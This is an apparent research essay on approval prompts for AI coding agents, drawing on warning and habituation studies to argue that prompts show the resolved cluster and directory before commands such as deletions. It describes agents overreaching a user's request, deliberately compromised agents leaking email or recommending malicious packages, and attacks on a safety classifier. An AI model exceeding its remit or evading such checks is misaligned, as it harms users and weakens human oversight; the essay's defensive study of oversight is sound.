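In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule for the whole Git repository, including every subfolder and any worktrees (extra working copies of the same repository). Claude Code offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, but the prompt shows the rule as a text pattern, such as `npm test *`. If the shop's two manifest folders are in one repository, a rule for `kubectl delete -f .` that the developer saved in the test folder would also apply in the live folder. In Manual mode, the afternoon's deletion could then run without a prompt.

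Codex appears to be stricter. Aident's *Codex Keeps Asking for Approval?*, a post on a software vendor's blog, describes a bug report about prompts that return after the user has allowed a command for the session. The prompts return because Codex includes the working directory when it looks up earlier approvals, so it treats the same command in another folder as new. The person who reported this evidently found it a nuisance, and so would someone whose agent runs the same tests in a dozen folders. But the extra prompt would have given the shop's developer the only chance to stop the second deletion.

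Each entry in OpenClaw's saved approvals records the path of the program file. A path-only entry matches that program with any arguments, though an entry can also restrict the arguments. The January documentation also described a check of the program file's version or contents, with a new prompt if the file had changed. OpenClaw lists no field for the directory or the cluster. A path-only entry for `/usr/local/bin/kubectl` would therefore not approve a fake `kubectl` elsewhere on the disk, but it would allow the real one to delete anything on any cluster.

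OpenClaw also uses the program's location to decide which commands can skip approval. A few simple text tools, including `head` and `wc`, can run without their own allowlist entry, but only if the program file is in `/bin`, `/usr/bin` or a directory the user has explicitly added. Being in the PATH isn't enough, so a script called `head` that a project installed wouldn't qualify.

A saved approval could also include the resolved target, such as "Don't ask again for `kubectl delete` on `test.shop.example`". The developer could then delete test deployments without further prompts, while the harness would still require approval before running the same command on the live server.

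## Do people notice cues that sit quietly on the screen?

People mostly don't notice cues that sit quietly on the screen, judging by experiments on web browsers and phones. When researchers removed a security label, changed it or added a warning that people could ignore, most people carried on as before. Warnings worked better when people had to respond before continuing, though people got used to those too.

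An approval prompt is an active cue, meaning that it holds up the work until the reviewer responds. But a line in the prompt that names the cluster is a passive cue, because the reviewer can approve the command without reading that line. So a reviewer may answer every prompt and still not notice which cluster a command will run on.

### Labels that went missing

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up account details online, such as the date of the last transaction. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the rest played a doctor with a test account. The researchers made the last three logins look progressively less safe. First they removed the `https` and the lock icon, which show that a connection is encrypted. Next they removed a picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank had told them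 to look for before entering a password. Finally they put a full-page warning in front of the login page.

The table counts the people who entered the password anyway, leaving out those whose behaviour the researchers couldn't confirm:

| Sign of danger | Everyone | People using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No `https` or lock icon | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
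| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Everyone saw the cues in the same order, so the experiment can't show how well the warning page would have worked alone. Still, the difference between a missing label and a page that blocks the way is large. Telling people to care about security didn't help. Of the role players who read that their doctor worried about the password falling into the wrong hands, 12 of 17 went past the warning, compared with 10 of 18 who didn't read this.

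One participant clicked through the warning, saw his usual picture on the next page and took it as proof that the site was safe. Similarly, if a context card shows the right directory but the wrong cluster, a reviewer who checks the directory first may feel no need to check the cluster.

A much larger experiment removed a different label, the company name that browsers used to display beside some websites' addresses. Those websites had paid for a certificate tying their address to a registered company. For two weeks in January 2019, Google's Chrome hid the name from 1% of its users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports that people submitted forms at almost the same rate with the name (43.45%) as without it (43.49%). They were also about as likely to let the browser fill in their credit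 card details.

The name had almost no influence on what people did in the experiment. The websites were genuine, so carrying on was always the right decision, and the results don't show that people would have fallen for a fake. But a missing name might be the only clue that a perfect copy of a bank's website is fake.

A context card should never signal danger by leaving something out. If a green "test" label disappears when the target is production, most reviewers probably won't notice.

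### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that don't

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared passive and active warnings directly. They told 60 people that they were studying online shopping and had them buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap electronic item through eBay, with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent a fake email from the shop with a link to a fake login page. What people saw when they followed the link depended on their browser:

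| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: dimmed page with a choice to leave or continue | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer: full page with a choice to leave or continue | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer: passive box with no choice | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the person had started typing by then, the next keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the input box. An approval card that fills in the cloud account late has the same weakness.

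Ten people is a small sample, and one passive warning design can't represent all passive warnings. But the result is consistent with the bank study, and the difference between nine in ten and none in twenty is too large to attribute to chance.

The difference between the two interrupting warnings is arguably more useful for designing an approval prompt. Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked like its warning for expired website certificates, which are common and usually harmless. Half the people who saw the phishing warning said they recognised it, compared with a fifth of those who saw Firefox's, and people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it. One explained, "Oh, I always ignore those". They had learned to ignore the certificate warning and did the same with the phishing warning.

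Many agent products make it easy to mistake a dangerous command for a routine one. A prompt for `npm test` has the same frame, buttons and screen position as a prompt for `kubectl delete -f .` on the live cluster. Egelman and colleagues recommend making serious warnings look different from minor ones. To do that for commands, the tool would need to know which targets are serious.

### Details on a screen that people have to answer

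The closest match to a context card is probably the screen that Android phones once showed before installing an app. It listed what the app could do, such as read text messages or find the phone's location. Users had to accept the list or cancel, but as with an approval prompt, they could do either without reading it.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues watched 25 Android users choose and install a shopping app while thinking aloud. After each person passed the permissions screen, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people they could classify, four had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew that the screen listed them. The other ten didn't know that the list existed, although they had accepted it for as long as they had owned their phones. In a separate online survey of 308 people, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they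 installed an app, close to the four in 24 who looked in the first study.

Three of the ten people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About nine in ten apps asked for at least one permission, so the list appeared nearly every time, whether or not anything was wrong.

Those who did read it often misunderstood it. The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed, and only 3% got all three completely right. People seem to have misunderstood the smaller text because of the large category headings above it. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". 35% of people knew that it let the app place calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card.

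A context card should therefore put the specific value, such as the server's name, in the most prominent text. If the bold heading is "Kubernetes" and `live.shop.example` is in small grey letters underneath, the reviewer will probably read only "Kubernetes".

Twenty-two of the same 25 shoppers did read other users' reviews before installing, because reviews told them whether the app was any good. On an approval prompt, the model's own description of the command may have a similar advantage. A busy reviewer wants to know what the command does, and a description like "Remove the finished test deployment" addresses that directly. They may not have thought to ask which server it affects, so they may overlook the address. If so, most people will read the description, even though it is the least reliable information on the prompt.

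### Making one field stand out

Thompson and colleagues tested whether people would notice a passive cue if it were brighter or better placed. They showed 1,180 people a picture of what looked like a Google login page, with the address `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com`. The page wasn't Google's, because the part of the address that identifies the site's owner is `tinyurl.com`. The picture had seven versions, which used colour and layout to draw attention to that part.

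The survey first asked people to name the website. Across all versions, 85% said Google and 13% correctly named the site in the address. The designs did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt about logging in. But the version that showed only `tinyurl.com` in the address led more people to mention doubts about the site, so shortening a value to the part that matters may help a little.

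This survey resembles a wrong-cluster command more closely than the missing lock icon does, because the correct information was on the screen, in its usual place, and contradicted what people expected. Even when asked which website it was, most people answered from the page's familiar design. A reviewer could likewise identify a deletion command by its familiar appearance.

Fewer people remarked on smaller anomalies. In another survey, the researchers put the wrong country code next to PayPal's or HSBC's company name, and at most 8% of people in any group remarked on it. One person who noticed wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." Someone reviewing a command might likewise notice an unfamiliar cloud region and assume it is legitimate.

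There is little evidence on colour, and the red production prompt remains mostly untested. Thompson and colleagues found no significant effect on people's comfort when Apple's Safari browser replaced the name of the company behind a site with the site's address in green. They also describe an eye-tracking study by Xiong and others, in which highlighting part of the address had no detectable effect, while telling people to look at the address bar helped modestly. Neither study tested anything as strong as a fully red background or used colour to mark the state of a system that the person was about to change.

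Designs that require some action on the field itself have done better. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested "attractors", changes to a security dialog that direct attention to its most important information. Some were only visual, while others briefly blocked the risky choice, giving people a reason to look at the field before they could continue.

In two of the experiments, a website appeared to require a browser add-on, and the installation dialog contained a clue that the software might be harmful. People were significantly less likely to ignore the clue when the attractor blocked the risky choice. The third experiment is closer to a long agent session. People answered the same dialog many times while the highlighted field contained nothing useful, and then something critical appeared in it. Those with a blocking attractor were two to three times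 as likely to make an informed decision as those with the plain dialog.

That is nearly the situation of a reviewer whose card has shown `test` thirty-nine times and now shows `production`. It suggests the field needs more than emphasis, although the delay would become tiresome on every command.

### What repetition does

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a signal after seeing it repeatedly. They don't decide to do this, so asking reviewers to be more careful may not prevent it.

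In a brain imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. People also look at fewer parts of an image they have seen before, because memory supplies the rest. A reviewer looking at a familiar approval prompt could therefore be partly remembering the previous one.

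In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) tracked how attention to warnings declined over a working week. Each of the fifteen participants lay in a scanner at the same time every day and rated the severity of computer warnings, which appeared for three seconds each. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed through a new symbol, a new background colour, a zoom or a jiggle. Attention fell within each day, partly recovered overnight and fell over the week as a whole. It fell more slowly for the polymorphic warnings, which kept their advantage for all five days.

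A scanner can't show whether people then make worse decisions, so the researchers also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. They gave 102 students access to what looked like an independent app store and asked them to install and rank three apps each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to refuse any app whose list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on these four before starting.

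At first, students in both groups refused about 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end of the three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warning changed refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and about 1.2% with the changing one, and these cuts compounded. Changing the design slowed the decline for the full three weeks but didn't stop it.

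The students knew exactly which permissions to refuse, so the decline wasn't due to ignorance. The permissions differed from app to app in both groups, but the group that did worse always saw them in the same frame. A context card with changing values and a fixed layout would resemble the warning that students learned to skim, so a tool can't rely on people noticing the word `production` just because it is new.

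Students who installed a dangerous app suffered no harm, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. This explanation fits the fixed-design group better than the other group, which had the same experience but refused more often. Whether or not it explains the results, reviewers of agent commands get the same lesson, because nearly everything they approve turns out fine.

Copying the jiggling directly would be a mistake. The students saw about five warnings a day, but someone who sees forty prompts a day would find constant changes irritating, and moving the cluster's name around the card would make it harder to find. A more modest version would change the layout only when the target differs from the previous one. This is an extrapolation from the experiment, which changed the warnings' appearance at random, whether or not the app was dangerous.

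### The right action in the wrong mode

Most of these experiments are about deception, but when a command runs on the wrong cluster, usually nobody has been deceived. The mistake is closer to what aviation researchers call a mode error, in which someone does something that would be right if the system were in a different state. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example.

In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg descended far too fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. The official inquiry considered a mode error one of the most likely explanations. The pilots used the same knob and small display to set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. A 3.3-degree descent appeared as `-3.3`, and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as `-33`. If the crew wanted an angle but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, entering the correct number would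 have made the aircraft descend several times too steeply.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots use cockpit automation, argued that such errors become harder to avoid as the automation gets more independent. An autopilot can change modes without a direct instruction from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, so pilots have to keep track of changes they didn't make. In simulator studies by Sarter and Woods, experienced pilots sometimes lost track of the mode even though the cockpit displayed it.

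Running `kubectl delete -f .` on the wrong cluster is the same kind of error. The command is correct for the test cluster, but the configuration file points `kubectl` at another one, and the agent may have changed that setting itself. Pilots still miss the mode they are in, even though they are more thoroughly trained than almost any developer and the mode is always displayed in front of them. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that a small label will be enough for reviewers.

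Reviewers have one advantage over pilots, because the prompt appears when they have to decide, while a pilot may have to notice a mode change at any time. But reviewers are also at a disadvantage, because they didn't enter the command and may not be sure which state it was meant for.

Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that `-3300` no longer looked like an angle. This put the difference between the modes in the number pilots were already reading, rather than only in a separate label. An approval prompt could do the same by showing the resolved target inside the command, as in `kubectl [live.shop.example] delete -f .`, with brackets marking what the harness added. This would put the server's name in the text reviewers already read, though no published experiment appears to have tested it on them.

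### Warnings that people do heed

People do not ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million real warnings. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For faulty encryption certificates, they continued past a third of Firefox's warnings but about 70% of Chrome's.

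Judging by the last pair of figures, design seems to matter a lot, because both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem. But they had different users and may have shown the warnings in different circumstances, so design probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that people don't click through every warning by reflex.

Laboratory studies may also exaggerate carelessness. In the bank experiment, 63% of the role players went past the full-page warning, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. People are presumably even more careful at home, where no researcher seems to have approved the task. The own-account figure is probably the better guide for approval prompts, since a developer who deletes the live shop will have to deal with the consequences.

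The warnings in Akhawe and Felt's study filled the page and required a choice, so the results don't show that passive cues work. All 27 of the bank's customers logged in when the only sign of trouble was a missing lock icon, even though their own money was at risk. The field data supports interrupting people occasionally, with a warning that is usually right.

### How far this applies to developers

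Most participants in these studies had no technical training. None of the students in the bank experiment was studying computer science or engineering. Developers read commands as part of their job, so they might do better.

Egelman and colleagues and Felt and colleagues both use a model from research on warnings, in which a person has to notice a warning, understand it, believe it and want to act on it. The warning fails if any of these steps fails. Training should help most with understanding. Many Android users didn't know what the permission "read phone state and identity" meant, but a developer who has set up a production cluster knows what `production` means. Such developers therefore avoid a large part of the problem with Android's permission screen.

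Training seems to help much less with noticing. The GitLab engineer who deleted the wrong database, for example, knew what `db1` was. Kelley and Bertenthal (2016) compared what people knew about browser indicators with their decisions to log in to insecure sites, and their conclusion is the paper's title, *Attention and past behavior, not security knowledge, modulate users' decisions*. In the phishing study, Internet Explorer users with more technical experience were, if anything, more likely to ignore the warnings, while among Firefox users experience made no difference. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note that experts also dismiss warnings that they understand but consider unimportant.

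A wrong-cluster command resembles a phishing page, even though no attacker is involved. A phisher copies a bank's design so that everything except the address looks right, and a wrong-cluster command also looks right except for the cluster. The cluster is easier to show clearly, though, because nobody is trying to forge the label. A harness that looks up the server address correctly can present it plainly, whereas a browser has to display whatever confusing address the attacker registered.

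A more important difference is that a phishing page is always a reason to leave, while `production` on an approval card is often correct. Reviewers whose agents regularly work in production will approve many commands labeled `production`, with good reason. That will tend to weaken the cue for the people who most need it, just as harmless certificate errors weakened Internet Explorer's phishing warning.

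The number of prompts also makes the reviewer's task harder. The students in the app-store experiment each saw about 71 warnings over three weeks, more than a third of which listed a dangerous permission. That was enough to cause the large drop in refusals. Someone who answers forty approval prompts a day would see that many by the end of the second day, and might not see a single command aimed at the wrong cluster.

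## Do reviewers of agent actions decide better when shown more?

Reviewers probably decide better when shown more, if the extra facts bear directly on the decision. In one experiment, reviewers with the most information about a request approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as reviewers with the least. But in another study, more information made people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate. In a third, most reviewers approved a command that was plainly dangerous from its text. None of these studies varied the directory, the cluster or any other part of a shell command's execution context.

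### One request, four interfaces

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in all. Half the requests were harmless and half broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different approval prompt. For the agent that was supposed to send an auditor summary totals only, the prompts would contain roughly this:

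- A short description, such as "send the report to the auditor".
- The exact arguments as well: the tool, the file and the recipient.
- The arguments, the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step in time order. One entry records that the agent selected the raw invoice rows.
- The same facts as the log version, with the relevant steps linked and a sentence stating that the attachment was built from raw rows. The prompt leaves the reviewer to judge whether that breaks the restriction.

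| What reviewers saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised around consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

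The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve. A prompt could lower it just by making people refuse everything, so approvals of harmless requests have to be counted too. Between the first row and the last, reviewers approved 37 fewer harmful requests and only seven fewer harmless ones. They seem to have become better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious.

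Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, which only rearranged them, may not have helped at all. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

The step from a short description to exact arguments is closest in size to adding a context card, since it gives the reviewer a few precise values and added about seven seconds. Unsafe approvals fell by 11.7 points. The paper gives no confidence interval for this change, but a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a range from about 1 point worse to 24 points better. The real uncertainty is larger because each person made several of the decisions.

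The log version added both the user's restriction and the history, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If reviewers mainly benefited from seeing the restriction, a context card that names the cluster but not the task might not help much.

The researchers' monitoring software also did better with more information. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it could compare the action with the user's restriction, but only 30 when it couldn't. Without that comparison, its false alarms also rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. This test didn't involve human reviewers, but a person who doesn't know what the user wanted can't make that comparison either.

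For some of the harmful requests, the screen showed both the wrong detail, such as a forbidden recipient, and the restriction it violated. Reviewers still approved 10 of 40 such requests with the log and 7 of 40 with the consequence version, or about one in five overall. A deletion aimed at the wrong cluster would be a similar case once a card named the cluster.

These figures may not carry over to developers at work. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, none of the tasks involved a shell, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Perhaps the biggest difference is that half the requests were harmful, because people who find a bad request every minute or two have a reason to keep looking.

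The trade-off also depends on how rare harmful commands are. If one command in a thousand were harmful and the rates in the table still held, moving from the short description to the consequence version would make reviewers refuse about 190 more harmless commands for each harmful one they stopped. It would also add about 11 minutes to a day with forty prompts. That might be worthwhile for deletions on a live system, where a needless refusal means a short conversation with the agent, but it clearly isn't for running tests.

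### More confidence without more accuracy

A clearer display can also make people surer of a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at a large technology company, with 12 participants in each. Participants judged the finished answers of a web-browsing agent and did not approve its actions in advance, but they still had to find the fact that made an answer wrong.

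In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six, the agent failed to find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of those people noticed.

The second study compared three designs for summarizing the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a command that deletes the objects in a manifest can look just as reasonable when it runs on the wrong cluster.

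For the third study, the researchers built a display around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Every participant judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary display:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

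With 12 participants, all three differences are imprecise, and the interval for speed is consistent with no difference. The largest effect is the rise in false confidence. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused it. The display based those ticks on the agent's own account, so it would also tick any step the agent wrongly recorded as done.

In Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment, by contrast, reviewers' confidence ratings matched their accuracy better when they had more information. One possible reason is that the facts came from a recorder that did not use the agent's own account. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, but this is another argument for filling a context card from the harness's own lookups.

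### Where attention goes

Overseeing an agent can narrow what a person looks at. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this using websites with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, doing eight others. They could skip a recording if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

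People avoided the manipulation more often when watching the agent than when working alone in 10 of the 16 kinds of design, equally often in four and less often in two. But they reported seeing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when watching the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. They often stopped the agent because it had skipped something, such as the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trick they hadn't spotted.

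Several participants looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The equivalent with a shell command would be to check that `kubectl delete` is the right program and `-f` the right option without considering which cluster the command would affect. But participants nearly always examined the action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. That is encouraging for approval prompts, although each participant saw only eight recordings.

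People are worse at noticing that the agent itself has gone wrong. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) secretly compromised the agents that 303 people worked with. In one task the agent recommended a malicious Python package, and in another it leaked information from the user's email. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. The share who noticed was 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious.

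All three figures are low, and the gap between the last two shouldn't carry much weight because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Technical expertise didn't visibly help either. None of the technical professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of the other participants.

The interrupting alert helped more when people could easily check the problem. In a web search task, where they could look at the results, the share who noticed the problem rose from 9.8% to 50%. In the email task, which took more work to check, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. A cluster's name should be easy to check, provided the reviewer knows which cluster the task calls for. A card that gives only a twelve-digit account number would be harder to check, more like the email task.

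Some of the people who missed the attack also said the warnings made them trust the agent more, because they took the reminders and alerts as a sign of a well-made product. A context card could similarly reassure developers who don't read it.

### What a high approval rate proves

The most often cited figure on inattentive reviewers is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't specify which users or what period the figure covers. A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

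Neither number proves that people aren't paying attention. Suppose one proposed command in a hundred deserves a refusal. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands, and someone who approved everything without looking would approve 100%. A reviewer who approved 93% might be refusing every dangerous command along with a few clumsy ones, or refusing commands more or less at random. Because most commands are fine, good and bad reviewers can both have high overall approval rates. Telling them apart requires the approval rate for harmful commands.

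Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual prompts but 39% of plans, and suggests that people read plans more carefully. That may well be true, but developers often reject a plan just to ask for a better one, while a request to run the tests leaves little to improve.

The same article does report an unsafe approval rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers approved it 86.4% of the time and refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

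About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, but habituation would produce this pattern.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its classifier, and it published few details of the commands or the prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live shop. Even so, 86% is very high for commands whose danger was visible in the text. If a deletion targeted the wrong cluster, the only sign of danger would be a value in the context card.

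The classifier made better decisions when it had more context. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety measures, attacked it and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the state of the Git repository and whether it was public. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The added context is roughly the kind a card would show, but the classifier processes everything it receives, while people may not read the card.

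Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make reviewers read what they are shown. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed every action individually let through about 40% of those seven. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending or deleting. They answered 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions went through.

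The rules themselves rarely let excessive actions through. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went through, people approved 133 at the prompt. The two groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so having fewer prompts didn't necessarily cause the extra approvals. Perhaps people who had written the rules saw each prompt as proof that their safeguards were working, much as some participants in Li and colleagues' study did with warnings.

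### What developers say about their own decisions

Developers say context matters a great deal to them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used their answers to write a survey that 115 others completed. The questions about permissions went to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had. Of these, 82.2% said they were more likely to approve a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the scope of the access was clearly bounded. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access, and 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for.

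If people approve commands more freely because they think the agent is isolated, they will be careless when it isn't, which is when a bad command can do more harm. An approval card that named the machine and the cluster could correct that mistake. It could also lead people to approve more commands, which is fine as long as the card is accurate.

Respondents could choose several descriptions of how they handle requests:

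| What they said they do | Share of 107 people |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

If many people look mainly at the file or the command, they may skip a separate block of context underneath, which is another reason to put the resolved target in the command's text. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. The real share is probably higher, since people don't always notice this in themselves.

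Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and social media, and relied on what people said about their behavior rather than observing it. Nearly half the respondents believed they read requests carefully, whereas fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. These were different people in different situations, but the gap is a reason not to treat stated habits as evidence of good decisions. A stated wish for more information is also weak evidence that providing it would improve decisions. In the survey, 47.7% wanted more transparency about what agents do, while 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

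Another interview study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), had similar findings. It draws on 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, who mostly gave their agents small tasks. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), these developers relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything. This is sensible for small tasks whose results are easy to inspect afterwards, but it works less well for a deletion on a live cluster, because inspecting the result can't prevent the deletion.

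### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would show developers the same commands with and without their execution context and compare the decisions. A search found no experiment that varied the directory, program path, account or cluster in a command prompt. Hossain and colleagues varied the information they showed but did not use shell commands, while Anthropic used coding prompts but does not report varying the context in them.

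The experiment would be fairly easy to design. Developers who already use agents could spend an hour or two working on a copy of the online shop and answer perhaps sixty prompts, nearly all of them harmless. In one prompt, the agent would propose `kubectl delete -f .` to clean up the trial shop while the production cluster was active. One group would see only the command, and another would also see a card with the resolved directory, cluster and server.

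Some of the tasks should require the production cluster, so that people couldn't succeed by refusing whenever they saw the word "production". The researchers would record how often each group approved the wrong deletion, how often it approved legitimate commands and how long it took. They could also ask people afterwards which cluster the card had named, to separate those who never saw the name from those who saw it and thought it was fine.

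In this experiment, people without the card would have almost no way to tell a good deletion from a bad one, because the text of the two commands would be identical. Some would refuse out of general caution, but they would refuse the good deletion about as often as the bad one. So the card should help even if only a few people read it. Nobody knows how many would, or whether they would still read it at the fiftieth prompt.

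Twenty people per group would be far too few. Suppose 95% of people without a card approved the wrong deletion, compared with 85% of people with one. If each person reviewed one such command, a standard calculation gives about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's study was several times larger than this would require, and its method of changing only the text on the screen would let researchers test dangerous commands safely. A study of that size could also include a third group whose card named the wrong cluster, to measure how much harm an inaccurate card does.

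A company could also gather evidence from ordinary use, without staging dangerous commands. It could show the card to a random half of its users and count how often someone refuses a command and then approves the same text in a different directory or on a different cluster. If the card helps people catch misdirected commands, this should happen more often among users who see it.

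## When should the context interrupt the reviewer?

The context should interrupt the reviewer rarely, mainly when a command would change something outside the place where the session should be working. In hospital tests of similar interruptions on thousands of clinicians, making people enter something prevented more mistakes than asking for a click. But each interruption takes time, and because misdirected commands are rare, even a fairly accurate alert will usually be false. Removing the agent's access to production avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

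### Four designs compared

Suppose the developer with the online shop starts a session to clean up the test cluster. The table shows what four designs would add to three of the day's prompts:

| Design | `npm test` | `kubectl delete -f .` on the test cluster | `kubectl delete -f .` on the live cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant line | Directory, cluster, account, branch | The same four values | The same four, with the live server |
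| Line shown when relevant | Directory | Directory and `test.shop.example` | Directory and `live.shop.example` |
| Mismatch highlight | Nothing | Nothing | `live.shop.example`, marked "outside this session's scope" |
| Typed name | Nothing | Nothing | A box in which the reviewer must type the server's name |

The constant line is the simplest design, but most of what it shows is irrelevant to most commands. The second design shows only the relevant context, as some shell themes do, but it works only if the tool judges relevance correctly. Both are passive cues, which people mostly missed in the browser experiments.

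*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* gives more encouraging evidence about passive cues. In this hospital study of about 2.56 million orders for drugs, tests and other care, clinicians placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record's banner showed the patient's photograph. The study didn't assign photographs at random, and a face is much easier to recognise than a server address. Still, the result suggests that a constant cue can work if it is distinctive enough.

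The last approval is a poor baseline for deciding what to highlight. Suppose the agent switches to the live cluster and asks to run `kubectl get pods`, which only lists what is running. The tool highlights the change, and the developer reasonably approves. If the next command is a deletion, the tool highlights nothing, because the cluster hasn't changed since the last approval. Comparing each command's cluster with a scope declared for the session that excludes the live cluster would flag both commands.

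The typed name is the only active cue of the four. In the table, the tool requires it only for a mismatch, but a tool could also require it for every deletion.

### How existing confirmations work

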